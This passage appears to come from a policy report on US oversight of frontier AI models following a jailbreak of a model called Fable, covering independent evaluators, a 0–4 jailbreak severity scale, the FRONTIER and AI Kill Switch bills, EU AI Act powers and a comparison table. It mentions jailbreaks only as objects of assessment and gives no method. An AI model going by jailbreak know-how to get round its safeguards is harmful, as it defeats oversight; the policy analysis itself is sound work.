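An independent tester could have settled the main factual dispute in June, whether Amazon's jailbreak let Fable do anything that other models could not. Rasser proposes that the new agency accredit several competing evaluators and use public funds to pay for the system, so that the system does not depend on industry fees. CAISI could supply the technical staff, but it has received only about $30 million since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI needs about $84 million a year.

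Evaluators would also need a common measure of danger. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide scores 0, whatever its other features.

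Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before then would have been dangerous, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner can already detect the flaw. Amazon's jailbreak would probably also score 0 on Anthropic's own tests, which is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to do the scoring.

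Rasser also proposes matching the response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a very dangerous ability behind weak safeguards could justify a temporary restriction. Anthropic would have put Amazon's finding in the first category, and officials would probably have chosen the second. Under Rasser's proposal, officials would have had to defend their choice before taking both models away from everyone, though the two sides would still have disagreed.

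### Proposals in Congress and elsewhere

Most of these ideas would need a law to bind officials. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, comes closest to combining them. It grew out of the larger draft Great American AI Act, which a safety group had criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

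The FRONTIER Act would not require a licence before each release. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The developer would get a fast hearing, where the government would have to prove its case.

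A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90. If officials issued one after the other, they could keep a model off the market for 135 days before they needed a new finding. That is far longer than either June restriction and about as long as the shortest estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Under this bill, the Commerce Department could hardly have withdrawn Fable without evidence of something much worse than what Amazon reported. The bill would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk. They might still try to use export law for another reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign military. The bill provides no money for the new office that would run the system.

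The bill has made little visible progress. In early September it was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, had pressed for a committee session that month and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

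The AI Kill Switch Act is one of two other bills that would give officials more power. Introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the concern that such an order could disrupt businesses that depend on the system, as the June shutdown did.

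In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that comes closer to licensing. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such a law would at least settle whether the government has the authority to hold a model back. But every covered model would have to wait for a test, even harmless ones, and an understaffed department could create a long queue.

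The Center for American Progress wants courts to review any restriction and Congress to be able to override it. Anthropic hopes the voluntary industry standard it promised in June will lead to binding rules. OpenAI has asked for a repeatable process. It also said in June that it was working with business customers on access that depends on the risk of each user or task.

Officials and companies were discussing some of these points by July. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who gets access at home and abroad. The framework finished in August may address these points, but most of the people affected still cannot read it.

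Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act already set out the European Union's powers to examine general-purpose models. Officials may bring in independent experts, but developers do not have to wait for approval before each release. The Act still leaves some gaps, and RUSI notes that the accompanying code of practice does not define the "appropriate access" that developers are expected to give outside evaluators.

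### How the designs compare

The table shows how much each design helps with the four aims of restriction and with the concerns of the main groups of objectors. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and they assume each design is used alone and works roughly as its supporters intend. "Vetted levels" combines a public version that has safeguards with a fuller version that requires identity checks. "Law with appeal" means a statute that requires published criteria, written reasons, independent testing and a fast appeal.

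| | Vetted levels | Blocked abilities | Results only | Time limit | Allied testing | Law with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aims** | | | | | | |
| Keep the tool from criminals | Much | Much | Much | Little | Some | Some |
| Keep it from rival states | Some | Some | Some | Little | Little | Some |
| Repair critical systems first | Much | Little | Much | Some | Some | Little |
| Test the safeguards | Some | Little | Little | Some | Much | Much |
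| **Objectors** | | | | | | |
| AI companies and business customers | Much | Much | Little | Some | Little | Much |
| Cybersecurity professionals | Some | Little | Some | Little | Little | Some |
| Foreign customers and workers | Some | Much | Some | Some | Little | Some |
| Allied governments | Little | Little | Little | Little | Much | Some |
| Critics of the secret process | Little | Some | Little | Some | Little | Much |
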